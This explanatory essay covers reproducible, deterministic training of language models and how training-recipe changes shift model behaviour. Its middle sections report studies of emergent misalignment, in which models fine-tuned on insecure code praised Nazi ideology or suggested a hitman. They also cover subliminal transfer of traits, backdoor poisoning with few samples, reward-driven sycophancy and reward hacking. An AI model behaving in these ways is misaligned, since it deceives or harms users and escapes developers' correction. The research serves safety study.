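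Some differences appear only between kinds of hardware. A chip can compute a × b + c with one instruction, called a *fused multiply-add*, that rounds once, or with two instructions that each round. Suppose a chip keeps three significant decimal digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. The fused instruction subtracts 1.02 from it and returns 0.0001, while the separate instructions first round the product to 1.02 and return 0. The method that compilers use varies between chips. RepOps, the library of operations that Gensyn wrote for Open-1B, always uses separate instructions.

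Chips also differ in how they handle *subnormal numbers*, which in the 32-bit format are those closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs normally keep them. RepOps can't make Apple's GPUs keep them, so it makes all the other chips replace them with zero too.

Different chips turn the same seed into different random sequences, so a seed alone isn't enough to repeat random choices. Even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the numbers can depend on how the program divides its work among threads. A *counter-based generator* avoids this by computing the random number at position i from the seed and i. It doesn't need the earlier numbers, so any chip can compute any part of the sequence.

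The order of the training data usually depends on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues instead define a single sequence of text windows before dividing it among the GPUs. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 30 would go to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of 8, but it would be used in the same training step in both.

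The last source of variation is communication between chips, which have to add up their gradients. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard software for NVIDIA clusters chooses its method based on the message size, the number of GPUs and how they are connected. Open-1B always adds the machines' gradients in the same pairs. Timed on its own, this step took 13% longer than the standard method on two machines and 3.5 times as long on six, largely because six machines don't divide evenly when paired repeatedly.

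Engineers who need only determinism can get much of it from existing settings. PyTorch has a mode that uses deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that the mode's guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform, so a routine software update can change the bits.

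### DeepSeek-V4's kernels

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for large-scale training. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted pre-training, post-training and the finished model's server to produce the same bits for the same token. It trained the larger of its two V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens.

In attention, it was difficult to fix the order of addition without leaving part of the chip idle. A GPU contains many small processors, and a fast kernel normally splits a long text among several of them, which changes the order of addition. Giving each text to a single processor fixes the order but wastes capacity. With 100 processors and 110 texts, for example, 90 processors would sit idle while the last ten texts were finished. DeepSeek wrote one kernel that gives each text to a single processor and another that splits the leftover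 texts among several processors but adds the numbers in the same order. Both return the same bits, so the server can switch between them freely.

DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library with its own, because NVIDIA's chooses its method partly based on the batch size. In most cases, DeepSeek also stopped splitting a single sum among processors. In the backward pass, each processor adds up its attention gradients in separate memory, and a final step combines the results in a fixed order. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so GPUs also send tokens to one another's subnetworks. The program works out the order of these tokens in advance, so their places in memory don't depend on which GPU writes first.

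DeepSeek claims "minimal performance overhead" for all this and reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats the split version in most major cases. It doesn't say how much training as a whole slows down.

DeepSeek also uses bitwise comparison to check new kernels. Its engineers write many kernels in TileLang, a language whose compiler generates the detailed GPU code. The compiler avoids approximate arithmetic by default and simplifies formulas by the same rules as NVIDIA's compiler. Engineers can also fix the data layout so that the generated kernel adds numbers in the same order as a hand-written reference. The two kernels can then return identical bits, so engineers can test for an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. A matrix multiplication that leaves out its last product can pass a tolerance test every time, but it would almost certainly fail this one.

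The test works only if both kernels add numbers in the same order, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document the order its library uses. Yang and colleagues worked it out from experiments and wrote kernels that match the library bit for bit on recent NVIDIA chips, apart from cases affected by a bug they found in the library. They also built a checker that groups variants of a kernel so that all the variants in a group are certain to return the same bits. An automated search for a faster tile size could stay within one group and speed up training without changing the resulting weights.

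### The falling cost of batch invariance

Outside DeepSeek, most published figures for how much batch invariance slows a model down come from running finished models. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the batch-invariant kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, or 61.5% longer. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the attention kernels available in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS still considered this slow enough to recommend the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

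Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, reduced the increase in time per token to between 4% and 17%. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change because the server picks a different kernel or different settings when the batch changes. Their system finds the few values that this choice depends on and fixes them in advance, at settings tuned to the expected traffic. A configuration tuned for another type of traffic took up to 4.17 times as long.

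These percentages come from different models and machines, so they don't measure progress precisely. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode was at least 59% slower than its normal mode, a much larger slowdown than LMSYS's average. But they tested their own system and the existing deterministic modes on the same machines, and theirs was 2.4 to 5.7 times faster.

Batch invariance can also remove the mismatch between the training and generation engines in reinforcement learning. When Xin and colleagues ran both engines with the same kernels and settings, the two gave every generated token exactly the same probability. A bfloat16 run of GRPO stayed stable with this setup and collapsed without it, though a whole training step took up to 18% longer. LMSYS had already combined its deterministic server with deterministic training settings and got identical curves from two reinforcement-learning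 runs of an 8-billion-weight model.

### Open-1B

Gensyn wanted outsiders to be able to check a training run on their own computers, so the run had to be deterministic on those computers as well as on Gensyn's cluster. Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, on six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. Gensyn published the data and code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash of the training state after every step. A hash is a short string computed from a much larger file, and two different files almost never have the same one.

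To check a step, an auditor loads the training state from just before it and repeats the work of all 48 GPUs, one GPU at a time. The replay program adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. It runs on consumer NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. Engineering problems interrupted the original run several times. After each restart from a checkpoint, Gensyn compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption.

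Donaghy and colleagues compared their software's speed with that of PyTorch on the same architecture and data. They tested both the production version, which does most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers (int8), and a version in bfloat16:

| | PyTorch, bfloat16 | Reproducible, bfloat16 | Reproducible, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second on one machine | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
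| Slowdown on one machine | – | 12.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Tokens per second on six machines | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |
| Slowdown on six machines | – | 8.8 times | 5.2 times |

The slowdown is smaller on six machines mainly because PyTorch lost more time to the cluster's slow network. The figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing on, as in the real run, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second on six machines, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many.

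### Why the two projects' costs differ

DeepSeek needed a fixed order of addition but could choose one that suited its own chips. So it could keep using *tensor cores*, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply small matrices in one instruction and provide most of its speed. Gensyn needed an order of addition and a rounding method that an Apple laptop could also follow.

Tensor cores are a problem for that goal because they add several products at once and round the results in ways that NVIDIA doesn't fully specify. RepOps instead uses a separate instruction for each bfloat16 multiplication and addition, which is far slower. Whole numbers avoid the problem because they don't need rounding as long as the total fits in 32 bits. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, and Open-1B's widest layers add 5,632 such products, for a total of at most about 92 million. This fits in 32 bits,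 so every chip gets the same total whatever order it adds them in. Open-1B could therefore use tensor cores for its int8 multiplications, which made it 1.8 times as fast as the bfloat16 version.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in engineering effort rather than the stricter goal. DeepSeek tuned its kernels for one of the largest training runs anywhere, while Donaghy and colleagues say theirs could be improved. For example, they computed the hashes on the host computer and expect that moving them to the GPU would save nearly all of the six seconds. The evidence for the two overheads also differs, since Gensyn published measurements against a fast baseline and DeepSeek only described its overhead in words.

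### Exact sums on AMD and NVIDIA chips

CertiSum, the method that Rhyner and colleagues developed, suggests that agreement between different makers' chips need not cost anything like a factor of five. It relies on MXFP4, a 4-bit number format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Every number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the scale, with a plus or minus sign. Measured in halves of the scale, these are whole numbers up to 12, so a product is at most 144. If all blocks have the same scale, a sum of 4,096 products can't exceed

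144 × 4,096 = 589,824

The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. No partial sum is rounded, so AMD's and NVIDIA's chips must agree even if they add in different orders. In practice, however, the scales differ between blocks, which makes the whole numbers larger. CertiSum computes an upper limit for each sum during training and accepts the chip's fast result if the limit is low enough. Otherwise it recomputes the sum exactly. On a collection of educational web pages, 99.2% of the sums in matrix multiplications were small enough to be exact in any order. But for attention and most weight gradients, the check rarely succeeds without much extra computation, so CertiSum uses slower, exact kernels from the start.

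Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The weights and optimizer state were identical on both when they used CertiSum, but with AMD's and NVIDIA's own kernels the losses differed from the first step onward, by up to 13% on the web pages. In another test, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during a run, and the final state was still the same as in a run on one GPU.

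On the larger inputs tested, CertiSum made a training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower than the same 4-bit training without exact sums. These steps were still at least as fast as those in the bfloat16 training used for comparison, because 4-bit arithmetic is much faster. The slowdown depends on the data, and steps took 16% to 22% longer on computer code than on web text. The evidence is narrower than Open-1B's, since it covers 200 steps on two data-center GPUs and doesn't include ordinary processors or Apple's chips.

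### What a replay establishes

If every step of Open-1B passes a replay, then the published recipe and code produce the published weights, by the same induction from single steps to a whole run. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that this is the only way to audit a large model, because nobody can find hidden behavior by reading its weights. For instance, a replay would reveal that a developer had secretly added training texts to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger.

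The audit has to cover every step to give that assurance. If a developer had tampered with a single step, checking 1,000 steps at random would find it only 1.2% of the time. At the speed each H100 reached in the single-machine test, one GPU would take about 15 minutes per step and 2.4 years for the whole run, so Gensyn asks many volunteers to check a few steps each. The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's RepOps software, which Gensyn calls "proprietary" in its report. Anyone who replays a step with RepOps will reproduce any mistakes in the software.

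An earlier attempt at the run contained such a mistake. In attention, each token produces a *query*, which the model compares with the other tokens to decide which are relevant. Gensyn's int8 kernel for the backward pass returned a gradient of zero for every query, so training had no information from the loss about how to improve them. A multiplier on the normalized queries kept growing to compensate. The team noticed only because the overall gradient began rising slowly at about 116 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the way through the planned training. They corrected the kernel and removed the multiplier before the run that produced the published model.

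A replay of the faulty run would have matched on every machine, because each would have computed the same zero gradients. Comparing the kernel's gradients with those of a trusted version could have exposed the fault before training began, but only with a suitable tolerance. With PyTorch's default tolerance, zeros would pass if the true gradients were below 0.00001.

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B's architecture in PyTorch with bfloat16, using the same data in the same order, and the published run ended with a training loss about 0.2 nats higher than theirs. (A nat is the usual unit of loss, and an increase of 0.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 18% lower, on a geometric average.) For comparison, Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by 0.2 between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens. The probable cause of the gap is Open-1B's coarser int8 arithmetic,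 which Gensyn chose to make reproducible training affordable. Ordinary rounding differences are an unlikely explanation, since the repeated runs by Chang and colleagues, on a model of similar size, stayed within about 0.01 of the average.

Exact repeatability did help the team find another fault. About 2,000 steps into an early run, the gradients in the first block of the network grew to more than 1,000. The team replaced the attention kernel, the data sampler and several other components one at a time, but the problem remained. It disappeared when they replaced the int8 layers with bfloat16 ones, which suggested that the fault was in how the program set the scale for rounding the weights. In a deterministic program, any difference between two such runs must come from the replacement. But the problem can still disappear by chance, because even a harmless replacement can act like a new seed.

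## How do changes to data, architecture or objective alter what a model learns?

Many different sets of weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and the training setup determines which of them the model ends up with. A change to the data, optimizer, architecture or objective can therefore alter how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data while barely changing the loss. Some changes alter this behavior a lot, but many alter it no more than a new random seed would.

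### Many models fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. They compare such a pipeline to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

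A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two input numbers. Suppose that in every training example x₂ is twice x₁, and the correct answer is three times x₁. The model then makes no errors whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 3

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Plain gradient descent changes w₂ twice as fast as w₁, because the gradient for w₂ is always twice as large. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.6 and 1.2. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, which cancels the factor of two, so both weights move equally and end at 1. The other parts of the recipe matter too:

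| Recipe | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A tiny penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| An architecture without the second input | 3 | – | 3 |
| One more training example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

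All six models fit the original examples (the one with the penalty almost perfectly), but their predictions differ when x₂ is not twice x₁. The original data doesn't determine which prediction is right.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in realistic models by changing only the seed. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. Some other tests showed much less spread, such as 0.3 points on images with altered brightness, so underspecification doesn't affect every ability equally.

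They also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But on sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, the correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

A model can also go wrong because a wrong solution scores well on its training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so a new seed would probably not have helped, and the developers would have had to change the data.

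### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

A small amount of new data can change a language model's behavior on subjects absent from the data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as praising Nazi ideology or suggesting a hitman to someone tired of her husband. On a selected set of questions, it did this 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

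In Betley and colleagues' controls, models trained on secure code did not show a similar effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. The second control changed only the requests, so the flawed code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. The 6,000 examples underspecify what the model should learn, because they would fit both a model that writes bad code but otherwise behaves normally and a model that is generally malicious. Training moved GPT-4o partly toward the second.

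Later work found the effect with other data. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The largest replication suggests that insecure code has this effect on relatively few models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed the result for GPT-4o and fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared every model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen because the answers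 were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The two teams disagree about whether developers can avoid the effect by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights every ten training steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their programming before step 40 and in their other answers only afterward. Because the programming results kept improving, they concluded that early stopping would not be a simple remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein observed a similar order of events, but in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Whether stopping there is good enough depends on how much the developer needs the remaining improvement.

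Early stopping may also leave part of the change in place. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training the two large models early, then tested them with prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. One model behaved much like its fully trained version, while the other behaved no worse than its copy trained on secure code.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

A careful reader could have spotted the problem in the insecure code data, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose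 the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Misalignment spread in the same way. The team first trained the teacher, GPT-4.1, on insecure code, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, ten times the rate for the controls. When the team used correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Cloud and colleagues call the effect *subliminal learning*.

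They prove that some transfer is to be expected if the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved a small distance from that start, in the direction Δ. For small changes, the teacher's output on any input moves by JΔ, where the matrix J says how strongly the output responds to each weight. A student that learns to copy this output by gradient descent on the squared error takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

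Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst at a right angle to it, whatever the inputs are about.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its preference for owls is w₁, and its output on number tasks is w₁ + w₂. The teacher starts with both weights at 0. Training on owls raises its w₁ to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns to copy this output raises both weights by 0.05, and so acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. But a student that starts at (0.3, −0.1) has a number output of 0.2. To match the teacher's 0.1, it lowers both weights by 0.05, to (0.25, −0.15), so its preference for owls falls.

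Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share theirs, passed traits to each other, while other pairs did not. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this is a matter of degree. They used the PolyPythia models from the earlier seed experiments, with 160 million weights each, and counted how many students liked the teacher's animal more than every control student did:

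| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (copies of one model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. In OLMo, a second family of models, transfer was again by far the strongest between copies of one model. For models that were not copies, sharing pre-training data increased transfer slightly more than sharing starting weights.

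Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model. It occurred only with LoRA, a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, and it was strongest when the correction was neither very small nor very large. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of their much smaller model. They used plain gradient descent, which needed a far higher learning rate than Adam to produce the effect, so failing to find the effect with one setting may be only weak evidence against it.

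*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this transfer, in which a trait corresponds largely to one direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the training data prevented nearly all transfer, and adding it to a model without the trait caused transfer.

Developers often have a model attempt many problems and then train it on its own successful answers. Subliminal learning works best in this case, where the same model is both teacher and student. Filtering the answers for mistakes or offensive content would not remove the effect, so Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine where training data came from.

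Harmful data can also be a tiny fraction of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights and measured how many malicious documents it took to plant a backdoor. The number stayed almost the same, even though the largest dataset, with 260 billion tokens, was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. A reviewer who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen documents is therefore less likely to find a malicious one as datasets grow.

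### Optimizers that favor different solutions

Engineers usually choose an optimizer for its speed. Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, often reaches a given loss in about half the time. It also tends to reach different solutions than Adam does, because it updates each matrix of weights as a whole, while Adam adjusts each weight separately.

Suppose a matrix stores two facts, and the model looks them up by multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) for the first fact or (1, −1) for the second. For simplicity, the correct result in each case is the same pair of numbers. The first fact appears in 90% of the examples. If all the weights start at 0, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is proportional to a matrix with the rows

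(0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5)

Multiplying the gradient matrix by (1, 1) gives (0.9, 0.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). Plain gradient descent therefore learns the common fact nine times as fast as the rare one. Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient matrix by its own size, so all four become 1. Multiplying the resulting matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), but multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so Adam at first learns nothing about the rare fact. Muon splits the gradient matrix into its independent patterns, here one for each fact, and gives them equal strength. Its step has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it learns both facts at the same rate.

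*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a one-layer model that Muon learns common and rare facts evenly however the model encodes them, while how evenly Adam learns them depends on the encoding. Adam would do just as well as Muon if the model looked the facts up with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). When both optimizers were tested on a task with many rare facts, both did well on the common facts, and Muon did better on the rare ones.

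Muon also lowers the loss, so this doesn't show that two language models with the same loss would differ in this way. After 10,000 steps, Wang and colleagues' 160-million-weight language model had a loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Some of Muon's advantage on rare facts may come from faster learning.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) gives stronger evidence that pre-training loss can be a misleading guide to how well a model will fine-tune. It compares Muon with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, by how much a model forgets when it learns something new in fine-tuning. Muon had the lower pre-training loss throughout, but it offered the better balance between learning and forgetting only after a small amount of pre-training, and AdamW did better after a larger amount. A developer who chose the optimizer by pre-training loss would therefore always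 choose Muon, even when the model would later forget more in fine-tuning.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose optimizers partly for the kind of solution they find. In one example, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits two classes at a time. By the end, it had forgotten much more of the early classes when trained with Adam than with Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. In a related test, the network trained with Shampoo represented what it had learned in fewer dimensions, even when both optimizers started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues present these small experiments as closer to thought experiments than to proof, and the results don't show how large the effect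 would be in a modern language model.

### Architectures with different strengths

The architecture limits which functions a model can compute. Ordinary attention keeps information about every earlier token, so the model can look up an exact detail from far back in the text. But the computation needed for each new token grows with the length of the text. To avoid this growth, many designs replace the record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size state that they update after each token. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) attributes the poor recall of such models to this fixed size. Training can't remove the limit, because a state of 1,000 bits can't record 2,000 random bits.

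A state that changes with every token suits tasks where the model has to update one fact many times, such as following a ball under a row of cups. According to *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), attention has no stable way to update a state step by step, while a purely recurrent model loses the fine detail it would need to look something up.

Many developers therefore combine the two designs. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) found that hybrids outperformed single-design models by an average of 29.5% on recall but only 7.3% on commonsense reasoning. On short texts, the hybrids did about as well as a model that used only attention to nearby tokens.

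*LT2* (2026) tests both abilities at once by having the model follow a series of swaps and then fetch the item that the result points to. All the models compared had the same number of weights, and each applied its layers repeatedly. With full attention, the model solved problems up to size 64 no matter how many times it repeated the layers. Three variants that used a recurrent state or a form of attention that needs less compute solved problems of size 128. One of them reached that size with eight repetitions but did much worse with four or fewer, so a change can add an ability without adding weights.

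These comparisons hold the number of weights roughly constant but not the loss, so the hybrids might be better at recall partly because they are better language models in general. The uneven gains suggest that this is not the only reason, but percentages on different kinds of test are hard to compare. A stricter experiment would train each architecture to the same loss on ordinary text and then compare their recall.

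### Objectives with side effects

Some changes to the objective look like ordinary savings. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to each possible next token. The vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, so engineers often compute the loss for only the teacher's K most probable ones. In its simplest form, this changes what the student should learn, even in exact arithmetic. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the full loss is lowest when the student does the same. With K = 2, the loss ignores the third token and is lowest when the student gives the other two all the probability, in the same proportion:

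0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375

Tang and colleagues measured a side effect of this shortcut. Their teacher had learned from made-up articles that people love bears, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text that never mentioned bears. The student picked up the preference at every K they could evaluate, most strongly when K was between 5 and 30. An engineer who reduced K to save memory could therefore pass on more of an unwanted trait. Removing 43 animal names from the loss greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

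In reinforcement learning, the objective includes a reward, and small differences in reward can have large effects. Many methods also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. If the strength of this penalty is β, the model that best meets the objective has probabilities equal to the original ones multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, β is 0.05, and the flattering answer earns 0.1 more reward. The flattering answer then becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the frank one, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. OpenAI encountered this kind of problem in 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

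A flawed reward may affect more than the answers it scores. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Taylor and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, led to emergent misalignment even when the examples contained nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models. This evidence about rewards is indirect, because fine-tuning on these examples changes the model's data rather than its reward. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with different rewards and compare their behavior on unrelated questions.

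### Changes with little effect

Underspecification allows a change to the training recipe to have side effects but doesn't make them likely. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code stayed about as well aligned as their controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate of misaligned answers stayed well below 1%. When Wang and colleagues used the Muon optimizer for only the parts of attention that decide which tokens are relevant, the loss fell only slightly, from 3.92 to 3.89.

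Different training data can also lead to much the same behavior. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three versions of a model, fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports respectively. They gave misaligned answers on other subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. A second test used misaligned answers written by the medical version. Fine-tuning made these answers more likely, relative to aligned ones, by nearly the same amount in all three versions. This test used only ten pairs of answers, none of which had been used to develop the method, so it could have missed smaller differences.

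It is also hard to steer training toward a better solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning-rate schedules on one harmful fine-tuning task, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model with the same or lower training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein did remove 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment by lowering the learning rate, but their model also learned slightly less of the task, so its training loss may have been higher. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how badly it would do on particular questions afterward, so the outcome was not arbitrary, at least for that task.

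Changes to pre-training data have had limited effects in some experiments too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study that tried four versions of the pre-training data and found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning in every case. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, changing the dataset along with the seed made models only slightly less alike than changing the seed alone. Variation between seeds can therefore hide the effect of changing the dataset.

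### Equal losses and equal averages

A loss is an average over many tokens, so two models can reach the same loss in different ways. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text depend on an exact detail from much earlier. One model has a loss of 0.1 on those tokens and 3.00 on the rest, and another has 4.0 and 2.96:

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 3.00 ≈ 2.97

0.01 × 4.0 + 0.99 × 2.96 ≈ 2.97

The first model gives the correct detail a probability of about 90% (e^−0.1), and the second gives it about 2% (e^−4). The second model makes up for this by being slightly better at everything else. Claude Opus 4.5's fast pre-training recipe reached the same loss as the starting code, but that alone doesn't show whether the resulting models were good at the same things.

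Rare behavior is even harder to detect in a loss. If a backdoor affects one token in a million and raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. In Chang and colleagues' repeated runs, rounding alone moved the loss by up to about 0.01, a thousand times as much, so even a perfect measurement of the loss would not let a developer tell the backdoor from a harmless rounding difference.

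Tests of behavior are more direct, but their averages have the same weakness. If a test covers eight kinds of misconduct, a model that deceives users 80% of the time and is otherwise harmless has the same average, 10%, as a model that misbehaves 10% of the time in every category. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently across eight such categories.

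The result can also depend on the exact prompt. Nief and colleagues passed on a fondness for wolves to a student model whose instructions began by telling it that it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the instructions instead said it was Qwen, its real name, it mentioned them in only 0.9%, well below the 8.9% measured before fine-tuning. A developer who tested only with the standard Qwen instructions would have concluded that the new data had made the model less fond of wolves.

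## Why can a behavior-altering change not be proved in the same way?

To prove a faster kernel correct, an engineer shows that two short programs return the same result. A similar proof for a new recipe would need a formula for how the new model is allowed to differ from the old one. It would then have to follow a whole training run and cover every input to the resulting network. Nobody today can prove a property such as honesty this way for a large language model. No theorem forbids such proofs, but the necessary definitions are missing and the work required is enormous. Weaker guarantees about training exist, and some cover the full training run of a large model.

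### The old model doesn't settle what the new one should do

For a kernel, the whole claim fits on one line. If F is the reference implementation and G is the faster version, the engineer has to prove that

for every input x, G(x) = F(x)

The engineer doesn't need to know what the kernel is for, because F gives the right answer for every input, including ones nobody has thought about.

For a new recipe, this equation should be false. Suppose a developer adds medical textbooks to the training data. The new model should answer some medical questions differently, but the old model's answers don't show which ones. Nor do they show whether the new model may also change how it talks to a worried patient. The developer has to decide, and then write the decision as a formula ψ about the new network N. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and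 Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form of the claim:

for every input x in a set X, ψ(N(x)) is true

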